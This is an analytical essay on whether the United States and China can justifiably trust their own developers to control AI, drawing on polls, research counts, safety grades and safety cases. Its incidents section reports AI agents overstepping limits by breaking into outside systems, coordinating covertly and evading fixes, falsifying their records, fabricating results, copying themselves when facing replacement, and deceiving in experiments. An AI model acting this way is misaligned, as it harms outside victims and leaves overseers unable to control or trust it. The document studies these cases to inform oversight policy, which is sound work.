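In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country 55 per cent trusted their own government to do so. The figure ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. Their confidence probably reflects political loyalty more than knowledge of AI.

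Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent of people across the surveyed countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 13 per cent trusted China, a gap of 31 points, compared with ten points between the international medians. Americans may be overrating their own side, but dislike of China could produce much of the same gap. In Japan, where people rating the two powers were not rating their own country, only 7 per cent trusted China.

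The American figures also fit poorly with the idea of national confidence, because more Americans distrusted their own country on AI (47 per cent) than trusted it. Among Republicans, 54 per cent trusted it, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. According to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua, Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 cites another survey in which only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any country surveyed, and the average was 54 per cent.

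Pew did not poll people in China, so its survey cannot show whether the Chinese public trusts its own side more. Its interviews ended on 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), well before the Hugging Face attack. People can also trust their country's regulators without trusting its developers, or the reverse.

To test the objection directly, researchers would ask officials in Washington and Beijing how likely each country's developers are to lose control of an AI system, and how sure the officials are of their answers. Neither Pew nor Friedman asked officials these questions.

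### From individuals to states

Governments rarely leave such judgements to one person, but deciding in a group may not correct bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, including reactive devaluation. Having a leader or diverse members made little difference. Carly Wayne, one of the experimenters, said the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea" (Harvard Gazette, *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). However, the biases the experiments are known for do not include overconfidence in one's own ability, so groups might still be less prone to that one than individuals.

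*Fortune Favours the Bold*, which presents a computer model of overconfident states at war, goes further and suggests that groups, organisations and states make individual biases worse. Friedman thinks the effect depends on the institution. Discussion can correct errors when people with different views bring new information, but it may push a group whose members already agree towards a more extreme position. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, adds that the experience of leaders and advisers can have both good and bad psychological effects on their joint decisions.

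Intelligence services can fail in this way. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Other evidence suggested, correctly, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts may have been too ready to believe that Iraq was building nuclear weapons because their work was organised around that one possibility. An agency that set out to learn whether Chinese laboratories were careless could make the same mistake unless it also looked for evidence that they were careful.

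Such an agency would also have little chance to learn from its record. Analysts of nuclear proliferation could eventually compare many of their estimates with what happened. But a forecast that a country will keep control of AI far more capable than today's may go untested until the country loses control.

Scientists who disagree with official policy can correct a government only if it hears them. American scientists are freer to criticise, while Chinese scientists have better access to officials, but neither advantage guarantees that policymakers will hear bad news about their own country's laboratories.

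Officials also tend to give advice that suits their institution. A defence ministry that wants more powerful AI has a reason to believe its suppliers can control it, while an agency that tests models has a reason to emphasise what might go wrong. These interests could balance each other if both agencies had the same access to the leader and the evidence. But foreign intelligence services look for weaknesses abroad. Unless somebody has equal access to laboratories at home, a government could receive accurate reports from every agency and still hear much more about its rival's failures than its own.

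## Does either country lead in alignment research, and would a lead justify confidence?

American organisations have published more research on AI safety than Chinese ones since 2019, although by one count China was well ahead in 2025. American companies also disclose more about how they test their models. This suggests that American developers know more about controlling AI than Chinese ones, but it is poor evidence that they know enough to control it. The counts cover a much wider field than alignment, so they don't show which country leads in alignment.

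### What counts as a safety paper

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), run by researchers at Georgetown University, tracks English-language research on new technologies. ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024 credit American organisations with 11,829 articles, or 21 per cent of the world total, and Chinese organisations with 6,772, or 12 per cent. But Chinese output grew faster over the period, by 365 per cent compared with 66 per cent for American output.

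ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers an earlier edition of the data, says a machine-learning model selects the articles using a "very broad definition" of safety that includes security and related concerns. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the researchers chose not to limit the count to threats to human survival. The ten companies with the most articles include Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

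Those two companies may be missing partly because of where they publish. ETO draws on a database of scholarly articles, which probably leaves out much of what developers post on their own websites, such as blog posts and safety reports on new models. The count also omits unpublished research and articles without an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The language rule must understate China's output, and the lack of company posts probably understates America's. An article counts for every country where any of its authors works, so a joint American and Chinese paper raises both totals.

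In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, counted only technical papers on the safety of frontier AI. It found nearly 15 a month from Chinese researchers over the previous six months, while ETO's much broader count for China works out at about 94 a month. Only a small share of the papers ETO counted may therefore concern the most capable models, though Concordia's figure is old and a new edition of its report came out in July 2026.

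Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead counts papers accepted at six leading AI conferences that contain keywords related to "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. It excludes company reports and blog posts. The United States' count fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812.

Including fairness research in the count should favour the Americans. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found that 337 papers, almost half the total, had an American first author and 51 had a Chinese one.

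| Count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, all safety articles, 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% |
| ETO, most-cited tenth, 2019–2024 | 30% | 16% |
| Stanford HAI, responsible AI, 2024 | 62% | 25% |
| Stanford HAI, responsible AI, 2025 | 26% | 53% |
| *Whose fairness?*, first authors on AI bias | 49% | 7% |

### How a share can mislead

The American and Chinese shares of safety articles rise in almost the same proportion when only the most-cited articles count. An American official therefore could not treat the American rise, from 21 to 30 per cent in the second row of the table, as proof that the best safety research is American. American organisations produced 1.75 articles for every Chinese one overall (11,829 ÷ 6,772) and 1.79 among the most cited (1,643 ÷ 916). About 13.9 per cent of American articles reached the most-cited tenth, compared with 13.5 per cent of Chinese ones. Within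 that group, American articles did attract more citations, averaging 235 against 172 for Chinese articles.

Changes in method can move the figures even more. The American share of all safety articles is nine points lower in ETO's new edition than in the previous one, which covered 2018 to 2023 and put it at 30 per cent. The number of American articles also fell, from about 13,500 (30 per cent of roughly 45,000) to 11,829. It should have risen, because the new edition replaces 2018 with 2024, when American researchers were publishing more. The fall must therefore come mainly from changes in how ETO classifies articles or identifies where authors work, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that both have changed. An official who wants a higher figure can still cite ETO's first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, which put the American share of the most-cited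 articles at 58 per cent.

The reversal in Stanford's figures is also suspicious. The number of American papers fell by half in a year when the total rose by 19 per cent. The Stanford researchers call the change sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That lead might explain why the number of Chinese papers rose, but not why the American number fell so far. The United States is still ahead in their count for 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

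Chinese researchers seem to have given safety a smaller share of their attention than American researchers have. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, an earlier count of AI research on all subjects, the United States had 36 per cent of the most-cited articles and China 31 per cent, a much smaller gap than in safety. But neither country gives safety much attention, and it accounts for only about 2 per cent of AI research worldwide.

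### Government testers

The American lead in papers has not brought much public money for testing. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 article, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal testing centre, the Commerce Department's CAISSI, at $15 million, and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. They give no source for either budget, and the two bodies may not do the same work.

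American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite. If CAISI tried to test all the American models, it would have about $250,000 for each. No federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. An American official who trusts the country's laboratories therefore has to rely largely on what they choose to disclose.

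China has no single equivalent of CAISSI. Singer and colleagues report that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025, describes itself as the country's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. But Lee and Hedlin say China still lacks a specialised central body with a clear mandate. Responsibility is divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, the national cybersecurity emergency team issued a warning about it, and a week later the Ministry of State Security released its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".

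Chinese companies can also have their models assessed by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says the academy has invited companies to register. These assessments are separate from the tests that regulators require before a public release.

Lee and Hedlin think China's main difficulty is that authority and expertise are in different institutions. Officials have broad power over technology companies, but some of their agencies lack the skill to evaluate advanced models. Many of the most experienced evaluators work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. China could fix this by giving the evaluators legal powers, which might be quicker than training new experts.

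### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used evidence gathered up to 3 June and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The table leaves out Mistral, a French company that came last.

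| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | D− |

American-owned companies received the four highest grades, but xAI, also American, ranked below two of the three Chinese companies. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

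The index may favour Western ways of disclosing information. Companies gain credit for reporting to a G7 scheme and signing a European Union code of practice, although China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. They also gain credit for answering the institute's survey, which Z.ai did and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports a related complaint from Mistral, which said the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral, like the Chinese companies in the index, releases open models.

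The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. To reduce bias, it gave its seven graders an explanation of China's AI regulations. One of the graders, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute also says that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba already result more from Chinese regulation than from what the companies did voluntarily.

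The grades for current harms depend more on how models perform in standard tests and less on what companies publish about their policies, so they offer a partial check on whether disclosure explains the American lead. Z.ai and Alibaba scored just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms, and well above Meta. Disclosure therefore probably explains part of the lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since Anthropic leads in this category too and DeepSeek still does badly. The tests mostly concern harm from present models, so a good result is little evidence that a company could control a much more capable one.

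Chinese companies have published very little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private. The review did not cover American companies, so it cannot show how large the difference between the two countries is.

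Several Chinese companies changed their practice in the following weeks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Meanwhile, disclosure has worsened elsewhere. An index of how much leading AI developers reveal about their models, cited by Stanford HAI, fell from an average of 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The American belief that Chinese AI companies are secretive was fair in the summer of 2026 but could soon be out of date.

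### From more research to safer systems

Even an undisputed American lead in alignment research would not show that American AI is under control, because a country's share of the research doesn't measure how much of the problem it has solved. A lead could justify ranking American developers above Chinese ones, but not confidence that they will succeed. No company received a grade above D+ for existential safety, and a senior Anthropic researcher has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

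Published research is also a weak basis for ranking the two countries, because the rival can read it. A Chinese engineer can use a method from a California laboratory as soon as the paper appears, and some Chinese laboratories reportedly count on doing so. American research on control may therefore lower the risk in both countries and narrow the difference in risk that American confidence relies on.

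Safety research makes AI systems safer only if the companies building them use it, and much of it comes from universities rather than those companies. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more of the most-cited safety articles than any other organisation in ETO's tables, followed by Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Other Americans had published plenty of safety research, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some cited competitors as a reason.

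National totals don't show these differences between companies. A loss of control could begin at a single laboratory, so a country with three careful developers and one careless one might be in more danger than a country with four mediocre ones.

### What the rival cannot copy

A country's lead in alignment research is some evidence that it can make AI safe, because papers contain only part of what researchers know. A paper may describe a training method that worked without mentioning the many versions that failed or the warning signs an experienced engineer would recognise. People learn these things by working on the models, so a rival could download every paper and still need years to build a team as good.

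Researchers also need access to the most capable models, as Anthropic argued when it defended building them. Chinese evaluators often lack access even to their own country's best models. Lee and Hedlin say that Chinese companies and government agencies also have too little computing power for evaluations.

American developers have used their access for relevant work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers on generative AI from companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic and from leading American universities. Between 2020 and March 2025, safety and reliability were the subject of 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers, or 20 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, the subjects most relevant to control. They published much less on what happens after a model is released and hardly anything on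 the safety of agents, though they may have done more on agents since.

The American advantage could be even larger if American companies are keeping their best safety methods unpublished. But Chinese companies may have unpublished methods too, and a government cannot base much confidence on research that nobody outside the company has checked. According to Stanford HAI's report, independent tests do not always confirm what developers say about their models.

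These points make it reasonable to think that the leading American developers are better than their Chinese rivals at controlling a given model. That would not necessarily make the United States the safer country, because its developers also run more capable models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's best model carries a 4 per cent risk of loss of control, and that the more capable American model would carry a 12 per cent risk if the same Chinese engineers ran it. If more skilled American engineers halve that risk to 6 per cent, it is still one and a half times the risk from the Chinese model.

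## What do tests and incidents show about each side's control of its own systems?

In 2026 several American developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. These break-ins contradict any claim that American developers already control their systems reliably. Nobody has reported a comparable break-in by a Chinese developer's agents, although in experiments Chinese models have lied, copied themselves and evaded restrictions. Chinese developers have less capable models, face fewer outside investigators and publish less, so their shorter record of incidents does not show that they control their systems better.

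### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while the company was testing how well they could hack. It had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

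Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

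The agents had worked out the hidden codes within hours. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents also falsified parts of the record of what they had done, though only on a small scale.

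OpenAI also published a technical report that records what its staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that agents were communicating |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
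| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Took the store offline, closed the known gaps and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on internal systems | Stopped the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

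Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the episode a "significant loss of control" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It fits a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control, which covers any situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It fits less clearly if the term requires that operators be unable to stop a system, because OpenAI shut the tests down soon after it understood what was happening. But OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem failed, and agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

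METR's investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It says it made some drafting decisions partly out of fear that other companies would be discouraged from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. These pressures would tend to soften the report, so METR is unlikely to have exaggerated. The evidence for the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little reason to invent those warnings, and more reason to claim, as it does, that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack.

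### Other American cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

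The search missed some transcripts. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case from January, which it had not noticed for about seven months. The model had taken administrator control of a machine and read one person's private information. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it stopped only when it used up its token allowance.

In October the company disclosed more cases. During an automated test on randomly chosen websites, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Their spam filter had already caught the message. Claude agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department.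 According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the agent that sent the police tip had been told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not been explicitly told not to submit forms, so poor instructions are part of the explanation. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, so the problem is not confined to the most powerful systems.

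Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* says that in May a Gemini model breached three companies' systems after Google's test environment left it connected to the internet. In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company during a security test. In June an OpenAI research agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Accounts differ on whether it reached private data. OpenAI apologised in September.

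Outsiders discovered some of the cases. In early September Reuters described thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, using a German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an informal group called Swarmchasers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

In Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), Oxford researcher Andrew Soltan says such break-outs happened only because the testers had deliberately turned the safeguards off, and that this shows why safeguards matter. Several of these models were indeed less restricted than the versions sold to the public. But developers have to control their models during testing too, because the most capable ones run there first.

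Testing can also work as intended. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI caught the fault before the public could use the model, but one of the world's leading developers had still trained a new flagship model that it could not get to respect its limits reliably.

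The American record also differs from company to company, so a general claim that "American AI" is or is not under control hides large differences. Xinhua reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models under deliberately loose conditions and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

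### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, and found it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In May 2026 the centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

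CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to dominate, so it has an interest in finding Chinese models inferior. Yet Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre found V4 more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary, says one head lost the job after four days in April and the next resigned in July. Khanna also asked why the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

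Britain's institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, so national bias is less of a worry. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that evaluators gave the model a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, and that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

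These results concern misuse and provide little evidence about loss of control. The evaluators asked Kimi K3 to attack the simulated network, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. American officials can fairly cite the tests as evidence that Chinese safeguards against misuse are poor. They would need tests that give agents a chance to exceed their instructions to show that Chinese agents are more likely to escape their operators.

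Frontier Security, a US-based organisation, reported that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the closed environment where it was undergoing a security test. The Korea Times cites the finding as evidence that American models are not the only ones that escape containment, but does not say how far the model got or what its instructions were.

### What Chinese researchers and companies have found

Chinese researchers have published much of the evidence on how Chinese agents behave. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents, many of them running on Chinese models, deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. The investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

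In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents bid for simulated contracts. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Models from Alibaba and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, and DeepSeek's did so in 84 per cent. After the agents learned from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The American models tested behaved similarly.

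Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools and missing files. Agents using Chinese models and agents using American models guessed answers, simulated results or made up files instead of admitting failure. The researchers said this was different from ordinary error because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. At Fudan University in Shanghai, an Alibaba model that came across information that it would be replaced copied itself to another computing environment without being told to.

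The researchers designed many of these experiments to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. The experiments are useful mainly because some of them gave Chinese and American models the same task. The models' nationality made little difference to those results. The Chinese researchers had no obvious national interest in this finding, since it reflected badly on Chinese companies too.

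A few cases happened outside such experiments. Developers linked to Alibaba found that ROME, an agent they were building, had connected to an outside computer without instructions and used their equipment to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. In September, DeepSeek said that agents in its production training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, after which it tightened access. This matches the warning in the paper its founder co-wrote that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

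The next month Swarmchasers caught a group of agents on Tencent's cloud service trying to extract data from Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to answer questions such as which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. The Indian Express's *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 attempts in 11 days, most of them unsuccessful. Tencent acknowledged "unintended" behaviour and said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models.

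According to the article, this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged rogue actions by AI agents, though DeepSeek had made a similar statement a month earlier. The agents did not break into private systems, so the case was much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whose model they ran on. Several told the researchers they were Claude, but NDTV reports in *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* that the researchers doubted this after analysing the agents' writing. Tencent operated the agents regardless of whose model they used, and outsiders told the public about their behaviour before Tencent did.

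### Why the counts cannot be compared

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many times developers run their agents, how often an agent escapes its limits, how often somebody notices an escape, and how often anyone makes it public. The table shows how these four factors combine, using invented numbers for two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
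| Escapes per million runs | 20 | 50 |
| Actual escapes | 20 | 20 |
| Share that somebody notices | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those made public | 80% | 10% |
| Known escapes | 8 | 0.5 |

Country B's agents are two and a half times as likely to escape on any given run, but the public would probably know of one case or none. If its agents were a tenth as likely to escape as in the table, the expected number of known escapes would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the public would most likely still know of none. An outsider looking only at the known cases could not tell whether Country B's agents were dangerous or safe.

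The United States resembles Country A in some respects. American agents are more capable, so they can get further when they misbehave. American companies have invited outside investigators and published long reports. Chinese companies have faced less scrutiny and, until recently, seldom published safety results. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had anything like the Hugging Face attack, because such incidents "might not be publicly reported".

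A Chinese developer that disclosed everything might still have no incidents to report. Anthropic's first search found three in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that had run 10,000 such tests would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one incident. The true rate was probably higher, since the search missed a case, and it would vary with the model and the test. But serious escapes seem rare enough that a developer with less computing power could go a long time without one and conclude that its methods worked.

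American openness has limits too. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had not given Britain's institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London suspects a commercial motive for disclosure, because a warning about a model's hacking skill "conveniently serves as an ad for it". That might explain why a company would publicise an impressive attack, but it is a less likely reason to disclose a fake murder tip that went unnoticed for two months.

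The total also depends on what counts as an incident. A list of American break-ins into other organisations' systems has about ten entries, but ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents. If China has no similar figure, that may be because nobody there has searched as hard.

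### Does either side already control its systems?

Tests show that the United States does not control its own AI systems, at least not the most capable agents tested. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered systems without permission, so the problem is not limited to one careless company. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing organisation Palisade Research, concludes in *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) that "we don't know how to reliably control these models".

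These incidents were only partly due to fixable mistakes in setting up the tests, though an American official might blame those mistakes alone. Anthropic's first three cases and the Gemini case began with an internet connection that should not have been there, but once connected, the models did things their developers did not want. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its main attacking model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Better barriers would contain such a model but would not correct what it had learned.

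China's developers have not shown that they control their systems either. DeepSeek and Tencent have admitted that agents went outside their limits, and Chinese models behaved much like American ones when researchers tested them together. No Chinese agent is known to have done what OpenAI's did, but Chinese models have also been less able to do it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese cases were not yet particularly dangerous, but that as agents improve, their misbehaviour becomes "harder for humans to respond to".

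These tests and incidents don't prove that either country will permanently lose control of a future system. The known agents were mostly trying to complete tests or errands, they did limited damage, and their operators could still shut them down. But operators must notice a problem before they can shut an agent down, and OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes took weeks or months to notice.

Developers also do not fully understand why their agents misbehave. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. The company suspects the cause was training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it is not sure.

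## When would a state be justified in trusting its own developers?

A state would be justified in trusting its developers if they could show, with evidence that outsiders had checked, that their systems would stay under control in actual use. Some such evidence exists for today's models, but very little exists for the much more capable systems that companies hope to build next. People at both OpenAI and Anthropic admit to large gaps in what they know.

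### The safety case

Engineers in other dangerous industries present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, and they think AI companies and regulators could use them too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965. They treat a safety case as a document for the system's whole life, so a developer would have to keep it up to date.

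To build one, a developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each with evidence. The claim that an agent cannot escape from its test environment might depend on the network having no gaps, on monitors noticing any attempt, and on staff stopping the run when a monitor raises an alarm. A critic can then look for the weakest of these claims. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff were one of the weak points, because they let the run continue after learning that agents were exchanging messages.

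A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If officials instead ask critics to prove that a system is dangerous, the critics will often be unable to, because the developer has most of the evidence.

The argument that an airliner is safe depends on knowing how its parts fail. Regulators want a catastrophic failure in its systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. No manufacturer could show this through test flights, since a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 300,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often each component fails and show that a catastrophe would require several to fail together. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model, because it does not divide into parts with known failure rates.

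On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to attempt something similar in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that they should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges each time models become more capable.

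The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines. Developers would repair training tasks that reward cheating, keep records of agents' activity that nobody could alter, and test their barriers by having models attack them. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that a second employee would look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, when staff responded to the alert but misjudged it.

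The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says that following them fully would be a huge improvement, but doubts that this would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like developers to count an attempted escape as an incident even when the barriers stop it. This is a good point, because a record of successful escapes is better evidence about the barriers than about what the model was trying to do.

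OpenAI has since gone further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company says that it has introduced safety cases and that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It relies heavily on such barriers because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

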